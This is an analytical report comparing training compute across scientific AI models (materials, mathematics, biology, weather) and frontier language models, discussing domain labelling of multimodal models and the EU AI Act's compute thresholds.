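| Model | Year | Parameters | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | 2023 | 0.4 million | 1 A100 for 8.3 days |
| eqV2 | 2024 | 86 million | 64 A100s for 6 days |
| UMA-M | 2025 | 1.4 billion, 50 million active | 128 H200s for 14 days, then 256 for 14 days |
| UMA-L | 2025 | 700 million | 128 H100s for 31 days |
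| PET | 2026 | 730 million | 512 H100s |

Adjusted for the peak speed of the chips, UMA-M used about 2,000 times as much chip time as CHGNet had two years earlier. Chip time is a poor substitute for FLOP here, because the models use different number formats and UMA's utilisation was very low. CHGNet was also tiny, so the early growth is weak evidence about future growth. The trend is clearly upward, but there is too little data to estimate a growth rate.

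Zhou and colleagues showed that much larger runs are technically possible. They ran a model with 11.5 billion parameters on two Chinese supercomputers, at up to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Processing 30 million examples took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so one pass through all 473 million would take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the estimate for UMA-L. The batch sizes they report would imply even more compute per example. But they used this model only to test the software. The model they trained fully has 1.1 billion parameters, 190 million of them active.

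More compute may not help much without more data. In experiments from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, Wood and colleagues found a regular scaling law and used it to choose UMA-L's size. But their models overfitted when trained for more than two or three passes through the data. Adding experts clearly improved smaller models but barely improved one with 700 million active parameters. They suspect that the size of the dataset was the limit. They also concluded that larger models were unlikely to do better on Matbench Discovery, a popular test of whether models can identify stable crystals.

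Users also need speed, because a simulation can take millions of steps. UMA-M uses only 50 million of its 1.4 billion parameters for any one structure, yet it runs only about three steps per second with 1,000 atoms. The smaller UMA-S runs 16. *ILMlip* (2026) goes further toward speed with a small model that isn't the most accurate available but simulates 10,000 atoms 920 times faster than an established model.

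### What the simulations cost

The DFT calculations that supply the training data can take more compute than the training itself. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, report that more than 140 million calculations took 6.6 billion hours of processor core time, or about 47 core-hours each. They do not convert this into FLOP. Assuming that each core has a peak of 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and that the software reaches 10% of it:

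6.6 billion × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 9.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is between four and five times the pretraining compute of UMA-L. At 30% of peak speed, the ratio would be almost 14. The first UMA models used only about half of these calculations, but they also trained on four other large collections. One of these was *OMat24*, which contains over 110 million DFT calculations according to *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and Fu, 2024).

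The gap is much wider in dollars, because an operation costs more on an ordinary processor than on an AI chip. At one cent per core-hour, the OMol25 calculations would cost $66 million. At $2 per chip-hour, all of UMA-L's training would cost about $190,000. Meta paid less than $66 million, because it ran nearly all the OMol25 calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute also went into generating training examples, in this case games of Go. But DeepMind generated those games for one system, while Meta released OMol25 for anyone to use, so the compute spent on that dataset can benefit many models.

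At 47 core-hours per example, it matters which structures researchers choose to simulate. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained three kinds of network on between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures, which they selected in ten different ways. They fitted each set of results with:

error = E₀ + (N ÷ N₀)^−α

Here N is the number of structures, E₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Within each kind of network, α varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the method used to select the structures. Methods designed to pick the most varied structures often did worse than random selection. The best predictor of a method's success was how closely the chemistry of its training set matched that of the test set. The number of structures alone therefore doesn't determine a model's accuracy, and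 a scaling law from one materials dataset may not apply to another.

### Models that propose new crystals

An interatomic potential can evaluate a crystal only after it has been proposed. In its 2023 GNoME project, Google DeepMind generated candidate crystals and used a neural network to pick those likely to be stable. It then checked these with DFT calculations and used the results as new training data. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* calls this cycle active learning. Earlier simulations had identified 48,000 stable materials, including 20,000 from experiments.

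GNoME's network needed little hardware. Zhou and colleagues list four third-generation TPUs, which would perform only 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP even if they ran at full speed for a month. The training data contained 89 million structures, so simulation probably took most of the project's compute here too.

Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model that proposes crystals directly by refining a random arrangement of atoms. According to *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, its crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generators. The team made one crystal and found that its target property was within 20% of the intended value, which is encouraging but only a single test.

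MatterGen was trained on crystals with at most 20 atoms in their repeating unit. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports that the model's results become unreliable above that size. Diffusion models also do worse on types of material with few examples in the databases, such as carbides. The researchers generated and screened 12,800 candidates to find promising materials. Better coverage of large and unusual crystals would require more simulations, and larger structures take the most compute to simulate.

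### Mathematics: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry

Mathematics has an advantage over weather and materials science because a computer can often check an answer exactly and with little computation. Developers can let a system search for solutions and train on the ones that pass the check.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (October 2022) applied this idea to matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the compute in neural networks. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications, but seven are enough, and similar savings exist for larger tables. AlphaTensor searched for such shortcuts by playing a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 7.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If Epoch AI counted it in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, this figure leaves out the compute used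 to play the games.

FunSearch (December 2023) used a language model to write short programs that attempt a mathematical problem. Another program ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the language model as examples to improve on. Epoch AI's training compute figure for FunSearch, 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, is 550 times AlphaTensor's, but this is the compute Google used to train the underlying language model for general use.

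AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, made its own training data. One program drew random diagrams, and a deduction program worked out which facts followed from them. Tracing a fact back through the deductions gave a theorem and its proof. A language model then learned from these examples when to add a new point or line to a diagram, a step the deduction program could not take. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for AlphaGeometry.

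### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the known facts and the goals that remain. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests possible next steps, called tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the most promising tactics, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

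When the search finds a complete proof, each step becomes a training example. The network learns to suggest the tactic that worked and to predict how many steps remained. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the network predicts the number of steps left in the longest part, which encourages the system to divide problems evenly.

In Go, every training game can begin from an empty board, but theorem proving needs a supply of different problems. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a false one could provide a verified example.

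The main stage of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, on chips with a peak of about 9.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 33% utilisation:

80,000 × 86,400 × 9.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Searching for proofs probably uses the chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. At 10% utilisation, the total would be 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, still about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero with self-play. Before reinforcement learning, the network had learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. One pass through that text would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so even 50 passes would have used less than half of the lower estimate for reinforcement learning.

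AlphaProof can also keep training on a hard problem by generating many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and learning from its attempts to prove them. The table shows how the success rate rose with the average compute per problem, again assuming 33% utilisation. The first two rows are for search alone, and the last two add this training.

| Chip time per problem | Compute per problem (FLOP) | Olympiad problems solved (%) | Putnam problems solved (%) |
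|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days | 1.3 × 10²² | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The Olympiad problems are non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, and the Putnam problems come from a competition for US and Canadian undergraduates. In the last row, training for a single problem takes about 18 times as much compute as Epoch AI lists for all of AlphaTensor. This compute arguably counts as training compute because the training changes the network's parameters, but counting it would make AlphaProof's total grow with every difficult problem it attempted.

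At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of this extra training for each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together reached a silver-medal score, one point below gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

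From AlphaTensor to AlphaProof, compute seems to have risen by a factor of about 900 to 3,000, but AlphaTensor's figure may exclude search, while AlphaProof's includes it. FunSearch's figure is for a general language model, and AlphaGeometry has no compute figure. These systems are too few and too different to fit a trend, and the series of specialised systems may not continue, since general language models can now prove theorems too.

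## Scientific models compared with frontier language models

No model built for a single science has matched the training compute of the largest language models of its time. In biology, the gap was smallest in 2021 and has since grown to a factor of more than 100. The table shows the compute of the largest language model at the time divided by that of a leading biology model. The figures come from Epoch AI, except the total for Evo 2, which comes from Brixi and colleagues. The language models include Minerva, which Google made in 2022 by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, and Grok 3, which took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and which xAI released in the same month as Evo 2.

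| Date | Biology model | Largest language model | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | ESM1b | GPT-3 | 61 | 13 to 290 |
| May 2021 | ProtBERT-BFD | GPT-3 | 8 | 2 to 38 |
| July 2022 | ESM2-15B | Minerva | 36 | 8 to 170 |
| July 2023 | xTrimoPGLM-100B | GPT-4 | 34 | 1 to 1,200 |
| June 2024 | ESM3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 45 | 10 to 210 |
| February 2025 | Evo 2 | Grok 3 | 160 | 34 to 750 |

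The ranges assume that each compute figure has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction. GPT-4's Speculative figure gets a factor of 30 instead. If a and b are the factors for the two models and their errors are independent, the factor r for the ratio is given by:

(log r)² = (log a)² + (log b)²

Two uncertainties of a factor of 3 combine to a factor of 4.7, and uncertainties of 3 and 30 combine to 36. Some of the ranges may still be too narrow, because Google hasn't published a compute total for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, nor has xAI for Grok 3. If Grok 3's figure could be wrong by a factor of 10, the last range would run from 12 to 2,000.

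Even with these errors, the gap very probably narrowed and then widened. The first two rows both use GPT-3, so any error in its figure cancels out when they are compared. The narrowing therefore depends only on whether ProtBERT-BFD used more compute than ESM1b, and it used an estimated 7.6 times as much, with a range of 1.6 to 36. The ratio then rose 20-fold by February 2025, with a range of about 2 to 180 if all four figures are accurate to within a factor of 3. The three ratios in between are too close together to rank.

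The timing of releases exaggerates the swings. At the estimated growth rates for protein and frontier language models, the gap should have widened only about threefold between May 2021 and February 2025. But Grok 3 used seven times as much training compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the previous record holder. If Evo 2 had come out a month earlier, its ratio would have been 23, lower than any in the table except ProtBERT-BFD's.

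Domain labels matter too. Counting Meta's Galactica as a biology model would bring the ratio back down to 8 in November 2022.

In its 2026 survey of biology models, Epoch AI puts the largest biology runs two orders of magnitude below frontier training. This agrees with the ratio of 160, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, but the check is weak because most of the figures in the table are also Epoch AI's. The gap has probably grown since, unless someone has trained a larger biology model without disclosing it. Grok 4 used about 230 times as much compute as Evo 2, and the press estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies about 450 times as much.

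Weather models are much further behind in training compute. Grok 3 used about 36,000 times the training compute listed for FGN, Google DeepMind's 2025 forecasting model. The ratio is about 9,000 if all four of FGN's networks are counted.

### Small models on their own tasks

These ratios don't reliably show which model is better at a scientific task. A weather model only has to learn how the atmosphere changes, and its network is designed to output a whole map at once. FGN outputs 87 million numbers per step, or 5.2 billion for a 15-day forecast. If a language model wrote one token for each number, 58 such forecasts would contain as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on. Forecasting this way would be impractical, however much the language model knew about meteorology.

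Protein design allows a more direct comparison. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, because many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Laboratories measure success by the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind.

RFdiffusion, a specialised diffusion model, had a hit rate of 19% in its developers' 2023 tests of 95 designs, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.2 had a rate of 10.9% (35 of 322 designs). Epoch AI's table has no figure for RFdiffusion, but it lists a related protein model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, at 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is almost five million times larger.

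The specialised model's lead is uncertain. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference between the two percentages runs from about zero to 17 percentage points. OpenAI also points out that a hit rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them and on what they count as binding. Each experiment had five targets, some of them shared, but the conditions were different.

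### How GPT-6 designs proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For the target IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the designed protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that arrangement. Users can give instructions in ordinary language, such as how many helices the protein should have. Specialised design models can't normally follow such instructions.

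In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. At least one design bound to each target, but the overall hit rate of 10.9% measures the performance of the combined system. Determining how much GPT-6.2 contributed would require a second experiment with the same shapes and no specialised filter.

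In the second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of proteins already known to bind their targets. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) did. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, but the task is easier because the model starts from a working structure.

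Results on computer-based tests were mixed. In MotifBench, a model must build a protein around a given structural feature. GPT-6.2's three-dimensional designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's, as 凤凰网 reports, while OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

Another test is docking, which involves predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein. GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time and the specialised model DiffDock-L 50%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). The original DiffDock took only 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, so the model with far more compute did better on this task. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still trail specialised ones at predicting complete protein structures.

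### Claude as an operator of specialised models

In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic asked two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to run whole design projects using publicly available protein models. Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, decided which of these models to use, improved the designs over several rounds and picked the final candidates. Anthropic reports that two outside companies made and tested the proteins and found binders for 14 of 15 targets.

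| Model and method | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets in one session | 22.6 |
| Mythos Preview, many targets in one session | 26.7 |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1 |

Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as the typical hit rate for protein design projects. Four of GPT-6.2's five targets were also among Claude's 15, so the higher hit rates probably don't come only from easier targets. But different laboratories tested the two sets of proteins, and a fair comparison would need hit rates for the shared targets alone.

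For well-studied targets, a general model's training data may describe earlier successful designs. Anthropic therefore included two novel targets, and Claude found binders for both. But none of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was a confirmed binder. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the more capable Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

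The specialised models did a great deal of computation during these projects. Each session with many targets had up to 12,500 H100-hours for running them. At 33% utilisation, that is:

12,500 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

This two-day session used more than a third as much compute as training AlphaFold 3, not counting the compute used to run Claude. None of the session's compute is included in any model's training total, so a specialised model with a small training total can still be part of a system that uses a very large amount of compute.

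### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, general models now do work that until recently required systems such as AlphaProof. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, were solving several Erdős problems a month. These are problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and some had been open for decades. Claude also improved a longstanding lower bound on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

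Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking a result is fairly quick. Quick checking favours search, but search helps more with some problems than others. Some Erdős problems ask for a single example with certain properties, so a program can generate candidates and test them. Others concern infinitely many cases, as results about the zeta function usually do. Calculation can suggest what might be true in these cases, but someone has to prove it.

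A proof checker can then verify the argument if someone translates it into the checker's language. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around one such checker, Lean, but a general model can use Lean as an outside tool, while it works or after it finishes.

This makes mathematics different from protein design. Lean is a set of fixed rules and took no training compute, so a general model that uses it doesn't depend on a specialised neural network. The protein models that Claude used were all trained on biological data, and Claude needed what they had learned from it.

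### Replacing specialised models or using them as tools

OpenAI's results support the forecast that general models will absorb specialised ones. The title of its paper calls GPT-6 a "universal foundation model for protein biology". The best evidence for the forecast is how quickly OpenAI's models improved on MotifBench, where GPT-6.2 was slightly behind RFdiffusion and the company's next model was well ahead. Cost could also favour general models, since a drug company that already pays for GPT-6 might prefer not to maintain separate protein models, as 凤凰网 suggests.

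But MotifBench tests designs by computer, and a protein can pass such a test and fail in the laboratory. OpenAI still relied on specialised models, including Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, to choose which designs to test. That reliance is a large exception, because good filtering can raise the hit rate even if the designs haven't improved.

Alternatively, general models may use specialised ones as tools, and Anthropic is building products on that assumption. Anthropic says its research software, Claude Science, connects to the models, datasets and procedures that scientists already use. The protein experiment shows that this can work with little human help. It doesn't show that Claude needs all of those models, since Anthropic didn't test Claude without them.

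Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This is only weak evidence of how much language models contribute to the science itself, because a researcher may acknowledge one for help with writing or programming.

Safety rules may also keep specialised models in use. In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking life science research in its most capable model because the same abilities could help someone develop a biological weapon. It planned to give approved scientists access. Researchers can download many specialised models and run them without permission. In Epoch AI's survey, 95% of frontier language models had documented safeguards, but such safeguards are rare among other biology models.

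Language model developers can also build specialised models themselves, a path between the two forecasts. OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro on protein data and found scaling laws like those for text, which let it experiment at small scale before training the final model. The model could take prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, unusually long for protein models, and its output kept improving as the prompts grew. OpenAI cautioned that better scores on computer tests may not make a protein model more useful in practice.

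For now, the tools forecast fits the laboratory evidence better, since both companies used specialised models to produce new binders. Absorption seems more likely for tasks that a model can solve by reasoning and code, such as mathematics and perhaps the design of protein shapes. It seems least likely for weather forecasting, where a small network can produce billions of numbers with little compute. A useful test for proteins would be to have a general model choose candidates itself, without Boltz-2 or ESMFold2, and compare the hit rate with that of the same designs filtered in the usual way.

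## How multimodal models change the count by domain

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, pictures and sound, so it has no single domain. This complicates comparisons of training compute by domain because the five largest training runs in Epoch AI's table all produced multimodal models. Counting multimodal models in every domain they cover makes image recognition look like one of the fastest-growing domains, while excluding them makes even training compute for language seem to have stopped growing in 2024.

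### Labels for models with several uses

Epoch AI gives such models several domain labels:

| Model | What it does | Labels | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reads text and pictures, writes text | Multimodal, language, vision | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gato | Controls a robot arm, plays games, chats | Multimodal, robotics, games, language | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| Galactica | Processes scientific text and biological sequences | Language, biology | 3.2 × 10²³ |
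| AlphaTensor | Finds faster ways to multiply matrices | Other, games, mathematics | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |

AlphaTensor is labeled a games model because DeepMind set up its search as a game, although nobody would use it to play games. The "multimodal" label describes the kinds of data a model handles, not its field of application.

The labels are also applied inconsistently. Gato has no vision label, although it uses images to play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can interpret images, has only the language and multimodal labels. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP both learned by matching images with captions, but CLIP has four labels and SigLIP has only vision. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built to work on mathematical problems, has the language and search labels but not mathematics.

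Most of these inconsistencies don't affect the compute records, because the models involved weren't the largest of their time. The exception is FunSearch, which would replace AlphaTensor as the mathematics record if it were labeled as a mathematics model.

### Counting by label

The simplest way to avoid overlap is to count only models with a single domain label. The vision model with the most training compute is then ViT-22B, at 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If we also count vision models that have other labels, it is Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,600 times more. The table applies both rules to eight domains, using Epoch AI's figures up to September 2025.

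| Domain | Record with this label only (FLOP) | Record with this label among others allowed (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student, 8.2 × 10²¹ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 61,000 |
| Vision | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2,600 |
| Video | VideoMAE V2, 9.7 × 10²¹ | Reka Core, 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 870 |
| Image generation | Parti, 5.1 × 10²³ | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 43 |
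| Language | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| Robotics | RDT-1B, 4.1 × 10²² | OpenVLA, 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Biology | ESM3, 1.1 × 10²⁴ | ESM3, 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Games | AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10²³ | AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10²³ | 1 |

The choice of rule makes no difference for biology or games, but it changes the speech record by almost five orders of magnitude, far more than the uncertainty in the compute estimates.

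Including multimodal models also changes the growth rate for vision. From AlexNet in September 2012 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the training compute record rose 5.1-fold per year if every model with a vision label counts. Over the same period, the record for models labelled only as vision rose 2.7-fold per year. Under the broader rule, ViT-22B never held the record, because DeepMind's image-and-text model Flamingo had already used 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in April 2022.

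Counting only single-label models also distorts the results. Language training did not slow down, but the language record stops at Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 because the larger models that followed could also read pictures. The same rule makes VideoMAE V2, a 2023 video-analysis model, the largest in the video domain. Meta's video generator Movie Gen used 165 times as much compute but is excluded because it also has a vision label.

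Counting only vision models without a language label doesn't work either, because Epoch AI lists LLaVA-OV-72B, a model that answers questions about pictures, under multimodal and vision but not language. At 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have the most training compute of any model in that count. However, its developers built it on the text model Qwen2-72B, whose total is the same to two digits, so nearly all of that compute went into learning language.

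### Splitting compute by training data

A more precise method would divide each model's compute among domains according to its training data. If 10% of a model's training tokens came from pictures, vision would get 10% of its compute. This can't be done exactly for Grok 4, because xAI hasn't published its data mixture. Other developers' models present a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models.

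Still, it is possible to work out how large the share would have to be for Grok 4 to pass ViT-22B:

1.9 × 10²³ ÷ 5.0 × 10²⁶ ≈ 0.04%

Grok 4 would match ViT-22B's compute if one in every 2,600 of its training tokens were a picture token. If the estimate of Grok 4's compute were ten times too high, the required share would still be only 0.4%. A model that can read pictures well has probably trained on more than that, so Grok 4 very likely holds the vision record under this rule too. The size of its lead is unknown, but a share of 1% would put Grok 4 at 26 times ViT-22B's compute, and a share of 10% at 260 times.

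Even when a developer publishes its training mixture, the split of compute between domains depends on the unit used. Meta reported how many pictures and video clips it used to train Movie Gen, so we can compare three ways of splitting the compute if we assume that all the clips were full length. Counting attention nearly doubles Movie Gen's total compute but adds almost nothing to the compute for pictures.

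| Basis for the split | Total compute (FLOP) | Pictures' share (%) | Compute assigned to pictures (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Number of tokens | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.9 × 10²³ |
| Operations, including attention | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.9 × 10²³ |

Tokens are a better basis than examples for dividing Movie Gen's training compute between images and video, because compute depends mainly on how many tokens a model processes. Movie Gen trained on about four times as many images as video clips, but a clip contains far more tokens. By tokens, the images account for less than a fifth of Parti's compute. Counting examples instead would raise that to 2.5 times Parti's compute and make Movie Gen the largest known still-image generator.

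The share of tokens from each kind of data measures what a developer used compute on, but is only a rough guide to what the model learned from that data. When a model trains on a picture with a caption, predicting the caption improves its language as well as its vision. Ge and colleagues trained small models on documents without using an image encoder, and nearly all the improvement was in language.

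### How Epoch AI and Our World in Data count

Epoch AI's database isn't tied to any of these rules. About 98% of its models have at least one domain label, so users can apply either label rule. But each model has only one compute total, and to split it by domain, users have to look elsewhere for the model's training mixture.

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, uses Epoch AI's data but treats multimodal models differently from one chart to another. Its *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025) counts a model once in each of its domains and includes "multimodal" as a domain of its own. GPT-4 therefore adds one to three totals, and Gato adds one to four. The totals show how many models belong to each domain, but their sum exceeds the number of models. The chart groups domains with fewer than ten systems under "other".

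In its training compute data, Our World in Data assigns each model a single domain, which can be "Multiple domains". This prevents double counting, but a model can move between categories without any change in how it was trained. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a log of changes to its datasets, records that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max moved from "Language" to "Multiple domains" in the August 30, 2026 update.

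If every model with several labels is placed in "Multiple domains", GPT-4, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all drop out of the language series. The last record-setting model marked "Language" is then Llama 3.1-405B, as it is under the single-label rule. Anyone using the chart to study language models therefore needs to include "Multiple domains", even though it contains some models that have little to do with language.

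### Choosing a rule for the question

Splitting each model's compute by training data is the most suitable way to measure how much money has gone into a field. Counting a model's full compute under every domain it is labelled with would greatly exaggerate the spending. Grok 4's compute would appear under language, vision and speech, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times what xAI used. Counting only models with a single label gives a lower bound on spending, but a very loose one for fields now covered mainly by general models.

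Another useful measure is additional compute, which is how much less compute a developer would have used by leaving a domain out. For a robotics model built on an existing model, this includes the robot training but not the compute used to train the existing model. The measure is harder to apply to a model that learns from text and images together, because removing the images might also make it worse at some language tasks.

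To estimate how much compute lies behind the best available performance at a skill, such as image recognition, a researcher can find the system with the highest score on a test of that skill and look up its total training compute, including any base models. The whole total is relevant because knowledge learned from text can help a model interpret a picture. Domain labels are a worse way to choose the system, because they show only that a model can handle a kind of data, not how well it does so. Grok 4, for example, has a speech label, but that doesn't make it the best speech recogniser.

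Regulators have a third purpose, which is to decide which developers have to follow which rules, often before anyone knows exactly what a model can do. A domain label is of little use for this because a developer could dispute it. The 2023 US executive order used training data to draw the distinction, setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union instead considers what a model can produce.

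### The European Commission's criterion

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training content. Under guidelines the European Commission published on July 18, 2025, a model is general-purpose if its training compute "exceeds 10^23 floating point operations" and it "can generate language (whether in the form of text or audio)". A model that generates images or video from text also meets the second condition.

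The compute figure rose tenfold during drafting. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), shows that an earlier working paper proposed 10²² FLOP and the ability to generate text or images.

The examples below show how the criterion would apply to some of the models in Epoch AI's table. They don't establish the models' legal status, because many of the models are old or were never on sale in the EU.

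| Model | Above 10²³ FLOP? | Qualifying output? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | Language | Yes |
| Galactica | Yes | Language | Yes |
| Parti | Yes | Images from text | Yes |
| ViT-22B | Yes | None | No |
| AlphaStar | Yes | None | No |
| ESM3 | Yes | None | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | No | Images from text | No |
| Gato | No | Language | No |

The criterion avoids the problem of models that span multiple domains because it doesn't consider the types of input a model accepts. GPT-4 meets it because it generates text, whether or not it can also interpret images. ViT-22B can only interpret images, so it would not meet the criterion however much compute Google had used to train it.

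The criterion is only indicative. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that meets it may not count if it lacks "significant generality", and a smaller model may count if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Gato would be a candidate for the second exception because it performs many tasks, but the Commission would also have to judge how well it performs them.

The law firm Freshfields gives two examples of narrow models that the guidelines exclude: models that only transcribe speech and models that only increase an image's resolution. A speech recogniser produces text, so one trained with more than 10²³ FLOP would pass both parts of the test, even though it can do only one job. Freshfields says the Commission treats language as a strong sign of generality because it is central to reasoning, knowledge and communication. Transcription uses language but doesn't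 need much of that range.

The estimation method can also determine whether a model near the 10²³ FLOP threshold falls above or below it. The Commission associates this figure with models of about one billion parameters trained on large datasets. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it. PPC Land reports an example called Model H, which has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, for a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies a plausible utilisation of about 49%, but by the 6ND rule the model would need 108 trillion tokens to reach the same total. If Model H had trained on 10 trillion tokens, counting operations would give 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

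Under another Commission rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. Google's Minerva would fall well below that threshold, since its additional training added only about 8% to PaLM's compute.

The AI Act sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to areas such as public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models, and the provider has to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

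The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so for now they determine how the Act applies to most developers in practice.

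## Why training compute grew at different rates across domains

Until early 2022, training compute had grown at similar rates in most domains. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to each for 2009 to 2022:

| Domain | Models | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 0.6 | 4-fold |
| Language | 36 | 0.7 | 5-fold |
| Games | 13 | 0.8 | 6-fold |
| Other | 19 | 0.5 | 3-fold |

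"Other" combines all domains with fewer than ten systems, including speech, robotics, driving and recommendation. The 95% intervals for vision (0.5 to 0.7) and language (0.6 to 1.0) overlap, so these data couldn't show that language was growing faster. The interval for games (0.0 to 1.1) is too wide to identify a clear trend. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that this might be partly due to a lack of systematic effort, since games research mixed a few very large corporate projects with much more modest ones.

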